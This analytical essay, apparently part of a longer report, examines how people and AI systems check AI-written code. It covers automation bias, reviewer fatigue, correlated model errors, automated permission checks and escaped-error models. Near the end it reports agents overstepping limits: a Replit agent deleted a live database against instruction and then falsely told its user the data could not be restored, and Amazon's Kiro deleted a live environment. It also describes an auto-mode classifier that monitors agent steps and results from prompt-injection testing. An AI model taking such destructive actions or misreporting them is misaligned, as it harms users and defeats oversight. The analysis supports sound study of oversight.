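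Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experts can still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

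There is less experimental evidence on code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Telling reviewers that AI wrote something may therefore do little to make them more careful.

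Some professionals are much better at resisting AI's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists adopted its error, with harmful effect, in 12 of those 120 readings, or a tenth, though they might have got some of the 120 wrong without AI too. They could compare the AI's diagnosis directly with the tissue image, which is easier than checking whether a cited paper supports a claim.

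### Do reviewers relax with practice?

The main evidence on how reviewers change over months comes from Yu and colleagues, since a 75-minute trial is too short to show this. The 400 GitHub reviewers they studied approved more of agents' work over time and commented less. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so.

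The changes under review did not get smaller, so easier work probably doesn't explain the rise. Reviewers who had dealt with several agents also became more approving of each of the three main ones, by about 9 to 10 percentage points. This suggests that the reviewers changed, not that one agent improved. But all the agents received updates in 2025, and this comparison includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

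Comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of weaker inspection. But part of that link comes from the measures themselves, because a request for changes needs an explanation and an approval doesn't. Reviewers who approve more will therefore tend to comment less. The median reviewer had also done only 17 reviews, which seems few for a habit to form. The pattern is about as consistent with reviewers learning what the agents do well.

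Agarwal and colleagues say this result contrasts with their own finding that more of agents' work is now reviewed. To test whether reviewers really are catching fewer errors, researchers could plant errors in agents' pull requests at the start and end of a period of several months.

### Knowledge

A reviewer can pay close attention and still miss a bug in code they don't understand. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects that understanding in a randomised experiment with 52 developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with access to an AI assistant later scored 17% lower on a test of what they had learned, and people who delegated the coding entirely learned least, according to *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026). The assistant impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and didn't save significant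 time on average.

Code reviewers mostly read and debug unfamiliar code, skills that today's senior reviewers learned largely by writing code themselves. A junior developer who delegates coding to agents from the first week may be responsible for approving their work in five years without having had that practice. In a passage quoted in *Vibe Coding* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that productivity gains "may come at the cost of skills necessary to validate AI-written code".

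One test after one learning task can't show how good someone will be in five years. The harm also depends on how people use the assistant. *Brainrot* (2026) notes that Shen and Tamkin's participants did worst when they used it passively. In another 2026 study, Sankaranarayanan compared people who used AI without restrictions with people whose use of it was structured to support learning. Both groups built software equally fast, but when they later had to maintain that software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the structured group. Maintaining software is more like real reviewing than taking a quiz is, though a real reviewer would usually have AI to help.

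*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from a logic-puzzle experiment, in which participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. This may be because weaker solvers asked for help more often. In the study's statistical model, skill was more closely linked to how much independent reasoning people kept doing than to how often they asked for help.

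Experts might lose skills they already have. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long time spent monitoring, and *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this to people who check language models. The best-known field evidence comes from a colonoscopy study. Experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains, the study followed only 19 doctors, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and secondary measures of detection did not fall significantly. This evidence is too weak to show that experts are losing their skills, and Shen and Tamkin's finding about learners is stronger.

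Developers' own accounts suggest that they now do less of the work that helps them understand code. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they reported that when working with AI they less often read documentation, stepped through code with a debugger or talked problems over with colleagues. They also said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do.

### Time

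Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent survey of reviewers, in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The table shows how review had changed, according to respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding. The rest of the respondents reported no change. Each row after the first covers between 242 and 317 people.

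| Aspect of review | More, or harder (%) | Less, or easier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with the volume of reviews | 56 | 22 |
| Changes that are too large | 60 | 13 |
| Authors who can't explain or justify a change | 49 | 26 |
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted | 47 | 19 |
| Pressure to review faster | 42 | 13 |
| Code that is subtly incorrect | 40 | 26 |
| Changes without evidence of adequate testing | 34 | 34 |
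| The same mistakes recurring across changes | 24 | 32 |

The problem is mostly that people have too much to read, since testing seems no worse and repeated mistakes have become a little rarer. About a third of respondents said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. One interviewee said of colleagues who ask for reviews, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Most also said review now felt less like a chance to mentor, so the shortage of time may worsen the shortage of knowledge.

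Only 9% of the developers invited took part, all at one company, and people who resent their review load may have been more likely to respond. Using AI to help with reviews was not associated with finding the volume easier to handle, although 78% of those asked said it had improved their reviews. The developers with the longest queues may have been the most likely to turn to AI.

Reviewers also say that AI-written code needs more of their time. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI. Nearly two-thirds initially trusted AI pull requests less, and 61.1% required more evidence before approving them. For AI's code, 55.2% said they were most often satisfied by reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for people's code. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% would block the pull request if it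 came from AI, compared with 19.4% if it came from a person.

These answers seem to conflict with the rising approval rates on GitHub. Reviewers may start out suspicious and then relax. Yu and colleagues found that in January 2025 reviewers approved agents' work about 7 percentage points less often than people's, but by June they approved it about 10 points more often. Another possibility is that people answer surveys by describing the review they believe they should do, but may apply a lower standard when they are tired and have a long queue.

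Lack of time can also make automation bias worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence from healthcare that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

### When checking pays

Suppose a task takes a person *h* minutes by hand and *c* minutes to check, and the AI gets it right with probability *p*. If the person checks every result and redoes the failures by hand, the expected time per task is

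*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*.

If a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 20 minutes to check, and the AI is right 80% of the time, the expected time is 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes. Delegation saves nearly half the person's time, even though one task in five has to be redone by hand. It saves time only if checking takes less than *p* × *h*, the AI's success rate times the time by hand, which is 48 minutes here. The table shows the expected minutes per task for other values.

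| Minutes to check | AI right 50% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 22 | 13 |
| 20 | 50 | 32 | 23 |
| 30 | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| 48 | 78 | 60 | 51 |
| 60 | 90 | 72 | 63 |

Checking takes longer when changes are larger or their author can't explain them, and many respondents in the survey by Newman and colleagues said both had become more common. Once checking takes as long as doing the work, a more accurate AI can't make up for the added checking time.

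The calculation assumes that the check catches every error. Suppose a hurried reviewer spends 5 minutes and catches half of them. The expected time is then only 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 minutes, and the reviewer looks almost three times as productive as a careful one. But one task in ten now goes out with an error. If each of those costs *L* minutes to put right later, the three options cost:

- no check: 0.2 × *L*
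- hurried check: 11 + 0.1 × *L*
- careful check: 32

With these numbers, skipping the check takes the least time overall if an error that gets through takes less than 110 minutes to deal with. The hurried check takes the least time between 110 and 210 minutes, and the careful check does above 210. A typo on an internal web page falls in the first range, and a wrong dose or a leaked customer database falls far into the last, though some harms can't be measured in minutes.

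These limits change as AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer has to spend about 33 hours checking for every error found. That is better than not checking only if an error that gets through would do damage equivalent to more than about 34 hours of work. A team could then reasonably stop reading its low-stakes changes. Careful checking can still be worthwhile for consequential work, but the reviewer now sees 99 good results for every bad one, and Bainbridge warned that people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

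### Checking without reading everything

Reviewers can often use their time better than by reading every line. Automated tests run in minutes, sampling shows whether errors are common, and rollback lets a team undo a bad change after it goes live. But each method has gaps. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have introduced a fault in how people view email nearly all of the time. The team noticed only after merging it. Rollback works well for that kind of mistake, but poorly for a payment that has already gone out.

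Warnings can direct people's attention to the cases that need checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the advice contained errors in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that automation bias can be reduced, although the traffic lights themselves depended on AI.

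People can also reach their own answer before they look at the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first. This works for a diagnosis that takes a few minutes, but a code reviewer would have to work out a solution before reading the agent's, which would use up much of the time delegation saves.

Sometimes a human check makes the result worse. Medical Economics reports that in tasks where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work significantly lowered performance. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues may be an example. Judging by its figures, the AI alone was right on about 88% of the 192 questions that three doctors rated, while doctors using the AI were right 82.6% of the time on the full set. In such cases a reviewer helps most by looking for what the AI couldn't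 have known, such as a remark the patient made in the corridor.

People also check harder when they feel accountable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. The effect depended on that feeling, so adding a name to a form may not be enough. It is often unclear who should feel accountable for an agent's work. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a main reason to pause the review of an AI's pull request, twice the share who named it for a person's pull request. It would help if the developer who invoked the agent had to check and explain the change before anyone else saw it. Newman and colleagues' respondents rated shifting work to the author in this way among the most useful remedies,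 along with more time and support for review from employers.

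## Can AI systems do the checking?

AI systems can do some of the checking. They may already be better than a person clicking through prompts at approving an agent's individual steps. They are less dependable at reviewing finished work, partly because a model that checks another model's output tends to miss some of the same errors.

### AI code reviewers

An AI code reviewer reads a pull request and posts comments, often within minutes. At the firm that aimed to double its output, 84% of pull requests got an automated review by April 2026, but such reviews seem much rarer for agents' work on public GitHub. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents since the start of 2024 and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number of agents' pull requests with an AI review grew from under 100 in the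 first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

In about 82% of these cases, the only AI reviewer was the product that had written the code, as when Copilot reviewed its own code. The researchers did not look for human reviews, so many of these pull requests may also have had one. They also missed AI reviewers that leave no recognisable mark.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers using 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev collection. It focused on those that reviewers had commented on without formally approving or rejecting. Maintainers merged 45% of the 281 reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people.

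The merge rate is a poor measure of how well a reviewer finds faults. Suppose 40 of 100 pull requests contain a serious fault. Maintainers may merge only 60 if the reviewer finds every fault, but all 100 if the reviewer finds none. The gap in merge rates could also come from how busy each project's maintainers are. When they have no time for a pull request, an AI may be the only reviewer, and the request goes unmerged regardless of its comments. A fifth of the pull requests reviewed only by AI were still open, twice the share among those reviewed by people.

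Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that poor comments were to blame. They searched the comments on the 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that maintainers had closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it contained keywords for problems such as crashes, security holes or slow performance. In 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were useful, and 12 of the 13 AI reviewers averaged below 60% useful comments. But a keyword search can miss useful comments, and the tool with the most pull requests in this group was GitHub's security scanner, not a general reviewer. The researchers also didn't apply the measure to merged pull requests or to people's comments, so they can't show that poor comments led to rejection.

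A more useful measure is how often developers act on a comment. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI ones. Developers can ignore a bot more easily than a colleague, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many AI comments weren't worth acting on. AI reviewers also often mark correct code as wrong, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. Somebody has to investigate each false alarm, which uses up some of the time the AI reviewer was supposed to save.

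### Approving an agent's next step

In the other common form of automated checking, a system decides whether an agent may take its next step without asking a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026.

A controlled study gives better evidence than these approval rates of how carefully people check. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

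Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automated check. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without being checked, because reading changes nothing and edits are easy to review later. For riskier steps, such as shell commands, a language model compares the action with the user's request and a set of rules. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged actions. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

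Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and developers with a real database at stake would probably check more carefully. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while judging the 52 real cases often required knowing what the user had meant.

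Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't work, but objects that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in material it reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when permission checks were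 bypassed, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection in that test.

Willison would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a bad decision does little damage even if nothing catches it. This seems right for consequential work, because checks can fail. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* similarly recommended running the new mode in isolated environments, but the company still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

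### Do the writer and the checker make the same mistakes?

Suppose an AI writer makes an error on 10% of tasks, and a checker misses 20% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the writer's mistakes, 2% of tasks go out with an error. Now suppose half of the writer's errors come from blind spots that the checker shares. The checker misses all of those and 20% of the rest, or 60% altogether, so 6% of tasks go out with an error. In general, the share is

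*e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*],

where *e* is the writer's error rate, *s* is the share of its errors that come from shared blind spots, and *m* is the checker's miss rate on the others. The table uses *e* = 10%.

| Errors from shared blind spots | Tasks that go out wrong if the checker misses 20% of other errors | If it misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% |
| 25% | 4% | 3.25% |
| 50% | 6% | 5.5% |
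| 75% | 8% | 7.75% |

If half of an AI agent's errors come from blind spots it shares with its checker, improving the checker so that it misses half as many of the other errors only reduces the final error rate from 6% to 5.5%. Choosing a checker that shares half as many of the agent's errors reduces it to 4%.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines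 AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value for *s*. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, or from errors in the official answers, which would make good models appear to share mistakes. Still, when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, errors the two models shared counted as correct, so the marker overrated models less accurate than itself.

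How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sampled several answers from each model and paired them with answers from another. Among pairings with at least one wrong answer, the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four examples.

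Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found similar evidence for code in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and checked which tests each program failed. About 66% of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, which a human reviewer is likely to overlook.

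The researchers then combined programs by majority vote, so that a wrong program could be outvoted. The average program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what they would expect if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the gain was only 24% of what they would expect. Even the best pairing of models didn't beat the strongest model alone. The study left out the most capable models and used contest problems, which are unlike most real software.

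People also share blind spots, so a second human reviewer is not fully independent of the first. Nogueira and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently often failed on the same inputs.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the material found 56 of them when reviewing it in a fresh session. A second review by the same model found 8 more, while a review by a different company's model instead found 29 more, for a total of 85, or 57%. Some of that advantage may come from the second company's model being a better reviewer, since two reviews by that model did nearly as well as the mixed pair.

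This is a single author's study without peer review, and Song couldn't verify some of the records for the same-model reviews. According to Song's logs, the writing model planted the errors on purpose, so they may differ from the mistakes it makes by accident, which it would be most likely to overlook.

Reviewing work in a fresh session matters, as does the choice of model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate work more leniently when they have just produced it than when they see it in a fresh session. A fresh session doesn't help if the reviewer sees only the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such a reviewer checks the code against itself instead of against what its users wanted.

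### Tests and type checkers

Some checks don't depend on a model's judgement. A test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected answers. A type checker confirms that the parts of a program exchange the right kinds of data, such as a number rather than text for a refund amount. How convincing the code looks doesn't affect either check, and a developer can repeat both after every change with little effort.

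A type checker would accept a $600 refund for a $60 lamp because both amounts are numbers. A test would catch the mistake only if somebody had thought of that case and supplied the right answer. Even a machine-checked proof depends on somebody stating the right theorem.

Code can pass a project's tests and still be wrong. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers had models attempt 212 changes that people had already made to open-source projects, then ran the projects' test suites. Code by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, passed in 124 cases, but when the researchers read the models' code, they found that some of the code that passed was wrong. In some cases the model had returned the old code unchanged, which will usually pass again if the project's tests missed the bug the first time.

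Tests also lose much of their independence when the same agent writes both the code and the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone caught about 25%. Both sets ran over 95% of the lines of code on average, so line coverage, which many teams use to judge their tests, wouldn't have revealed the difference. The models that had written the code in the same conversation probably copied its mistakes into the tests' expected answers.

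These rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that AI-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults in AI-written code, even when the model received inputs that triggered the fault and a description of the correct behaviour.

One study, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), found a much better result. AI-written tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 17%. The comparison favours the AI because the model was given relevant context about each bug, while the human-written tests were for general use. It still shows that AI-written tests can be valuable when the model has good information about what might be wrong.

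A team that wants its tests to check the code independently should have a model write them from the task description, in a session that doesn't include the code. A person who knows what the software is for should then check the tests' expected results, because a mistake in them can let faulty code pass.

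## Are more mistakes getting through?

More mistakes are probably reaching users, mainly because there is much more code. It is less clear whether an agent's change is more likely than a person's to contain a serious mistake. In one direct comparison, agents' merged changes needed fixing about 1.6 times as often as people's, but other studies find little difference. Nobody has counted all the errors that reached users before and after a company began to delegate.

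### A model of escaped errors

The number of serious errors that get into use is roughly

*V* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*),

where *V* is the number of changes, *e* is the share with a serious error, *c* is review coverage and *d* is the chance that a review catches the error.

Two of these quantities are known for the firm that He and colleagues studied. For every 100 pull requests it had in early 2025, it had 310 in April 2026, while coverage fell from 89% to 68%. Its records don't include *e* or *d*, so the calculation below assumes that *e* is 5% and *d* is 50%.

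- Early 2025: 100 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.89 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8 escaped errors
- April 2026: 310 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.68 × 0.5) ≈ 10.2 escaped errors

The number of errors that get past review grows 3.7-fold, mostly because the volume of work grows 3.1-fold. Thinner review accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.2. To keep the number level, the firm would have had to cut its error rate from 5% to about 1.4%.

The 3.7 figure depends on how good the reviews are, but not on the assumed error rate, as long as that rate stays the same.

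| Chance that a review catches an error | Growth in escaped errors | Error rate needed to keep them level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1-fold | 1.6% |
| 20% | 3.3-fold | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3.7-fold | 1.4% |
| 80% | 4.9-fold | 1.0% |

Skipping reviews does more harm at a firm whose reviewers are careful than at one whose reviewers catch few errors. Reviews may also have become less careful, since fewer of them had comments. If *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, fell from 50% to 40%, escaped errors would grow about 4.1-fold.

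The median pull request at the firm also grew, from 35 lines to 61, and a longer change has more places for a mistake. If errors rose in proportion to the median length, the number that get through would grow more than sixfold.

In the basic version of the model, the number of escaped errors more than triples, but the share of pull requests with an escaped error rises only from 2.8% to 3.3%. A rise that small would be hard to detect in the revert rate, so the firm's flat revert rate is weak evidence against the model.

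If automated review covers a share *a* of pull requests and catches a share *m* of the errors that people missed in them, it multiplies the number of escaped errors by (1 − *a* × *m*). Its coverage at the firm rose from about 19% to 84%. With *m* at 30%, also an assumption, escaped errors rise from 2.6 to 7.7, still nearly triple. Cancelling the increase would take an *m* of about 92%, which seems unachievable for now because AI reviewers miss many of the same errors as AI writers.

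The model leaves out any change in *e*, which could have risen or fallen. Newer AI models make fewer mistakes on a given task, but people also give them harder tasks.

### Do agents' changes need more repairs?

The closest available measure of escaped errors is how often developers have to fix a change after merging it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared 2,012 merged pull requests by agents with 4,063 by people in popular GitHub projects, up to June 2025. It looked for later pull requests that repaired the specific change within 30 days. A language model judged which candidates were fixes, and a human check found it was right in 90% of the cases it called fixes.

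Of the changes made by agents, 3.68% needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of those made by people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The interval is wide because only 74 changes by agents and 95 by people were fixed.

The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers searched for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset, which includes only a sample of human work. People made 89% of the fixes found for people's changes, while about 70% of the fixes to an agent's changes came from the same agent. If the missing human pull requests included many fixes, the study would have missed more fixes to people's code than to agents' code. It also couldn't count errors in either group's code that nobody noticed within a month.

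*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers changed or removed lines written by AI agents at about the same overall rate as lines written by people, but they made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, to agents' lines at a 46% higher rate.

Their study also found that the maintenance burden of agents' code was about 6% higher for each extra 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. This is consistent with review catching errors. But projects that skip review may also have weaker tests or less experienced maintainers, so the link doesn't show how much reviewing more changes would help.

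### Does agents' code get rewritten sooner?

Much of the public argument about AI and code quality concerns churn, meaning how soon developers rewrite or delete new code. GitClear, which sells software analytics, examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that churn rose as AI assistants spread. But its figures didn't separate lines written by agents from lines written by people.

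Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (*Will It Survive?*, 2026) made that separation for 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects, which they followed until the end of 2025. Developers modified agents' lines at a rate 17% lower than people's when every pull request counted equally. When every line counted equally, a few very large pull requests dominated the result, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

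The same team then tested how much such choices matter by running 88 versions of the analysis on nearly the same code (*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, 2026). For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost every version showed that the code did not get rewritten sooner. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. Across projects, 15 of 22 versions showed Devin's code getting rewritten sooner when they treated each line as independent evidence, but only 3 did after allowing for the tendency of lines in one project to change together.

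That allowance is clearly right. If a project reformats 10,000 lines in one afternoon, it has made one decision, not 10,000.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* also casts some doubt on the 46% figure. When the researchers applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on how they identified corrections. Xia and Miller sorted commits mainly by keywords and used a language model for unclear cases. They checked 100 commits by hand, and the results closely matched their sorting. The re-analysis also used older code from other projects, so it doesn't refute their finding. Higher repair rates for agents' code are plausible, but the size of the gap is unsettled.

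Churn is a poor measure of errors. Developers rewrite good code when a feature grows, and bad code can stay in place for years if nobody looks at it or dares to change it.

### Security flaws

Estimates of how often AI-written code has security flaws range from under 2% to 45%, largely because they count different things.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites the highest figure, from work by Wessling in which 45% of code samples generated by AI models failed security tests. Newer and larger models did no better. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) reports a scan of 7,703 GitHub files whose developers credited an AI tool, which found an identifiable vulnerability in about 12%. More than 90% of the scanned files came from ChatGPT, so the result mostly describes code that people copied from a chatbot.

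The lowest figure comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which used automated scanners to check code before and after 302,579 AI-written commits. About 1.7% of the commits introduced a possible security problem. The rate may be low partly because a commit can change only a few lines, while a whole file has many more chances for a flaw. Developers may also have corrected the worst code before committing it.

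In that study, AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. But the study gives no such ratio for human commits, and anyone who mostly writes new code will add more flaws than they remove. The scanners also flag risky patterns that an attacker may have no way to exploit.

Xia and Miller did compare agents with people, and found that agents' contributions introduced more security weaknesses in the code itself and more dependencies with known vulnerabilities. This is better evidence that agents' code is less secure, though it also comes from scanners rather than actual attacks.

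The harm from a mistake depends partly on where the code is used. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found AI-written code concentrated in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. It also found that flaws introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files when review was shallow. If companies also give agents the sensitive parts, the same error rate will do more damage.

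### Is the code harder to maintain?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether AI makes software harder to work on. One of them, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code scanners rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 42%, and both stayed high.

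*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. The first group added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Different developers then extended a randomly assigned version without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used AI.

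Both results can be right, because the experiment tested one feature of limited size, while the projects in the Cursor study kept growing. Adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings once the researchers accounted for the size of each project's code. Most of the extra warnings seem to have come from having more code, just as most of the extra escaped errors in the model come from *V*. However, the code was still about 9% more complex than its size would explain.

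The extra code could slow later work even if each line was no worse. Projects whose complexity and warnings rose tended to add less code the following month, which may help explain why the early gain in speed faded.

Both studies describe older ways of working. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, when participants mostly used code completion and chat and had to put the solution together themselves. A developer who merges an agent's pull request without reading it may leave the next person with code that is much harder to understand.

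### Failures in live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, which was false.

Lemkin's instruction was only text, and nothing in the system stopped the agent from reaching the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically. Separating them is a better remedy than a more strongly worded instruction because it works even when the agent ignores instructions.

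Amazon had a similar failure in December 2025. According to the Financial Times, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. A service that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours in part of China. When the newspaper reported this in February 2026, Amazon called it "user error, not AI error", because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It said it had since required peer review for access to live systems.

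Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage. But deciding what an agent can access is part of delegating work to it, so a permissions mistake is also a delegation mistake.

Amazon's shopping site had its own outages in March 2026, one lasting nearly six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors, and that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to sign off such changes. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed wrong advice that a tool drew from an outdated internal page.

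By Amazon's account, the March case belongs on the first step of the ladder of delegation, where AI suggests and a person acts. News reports can easily group it with the December case, although an agent took the harmful action only in December. Requiring sign-off on code changes raises review coverage, but a senior engineer who relies on the same outdated page won't catch the mistake. Sign-off on code also can't stop an agent that already has permission to delete a live system.

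Cases like these show how delegation can fail, but not how often. Companies seldom publish the causes of small outages, and reporters have more reason to cover an outage if AI was involved. These cases also don't show how many AI-assisted changes caused no trouble. Suppose AI had a part in 8 of a company's 10 outages. If 90% of the company's changes were AI-assisted, an AI-assisted change was less than half as likely as any other change to cause an outage. If only 40% were, it was six times as likely.

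### How long mistakes go unnoticed

The number of undiscovered errors at any moment is roughly the number that get through each month times the average number of months it takes to find one. If *V* in the model is a monthly figure and an error takes three months to find, about 8 errors were undiscovered at any one time in early 2025 and about 31 in April 2026. To get back to 8, the firm would have to find each error in about 24 days.

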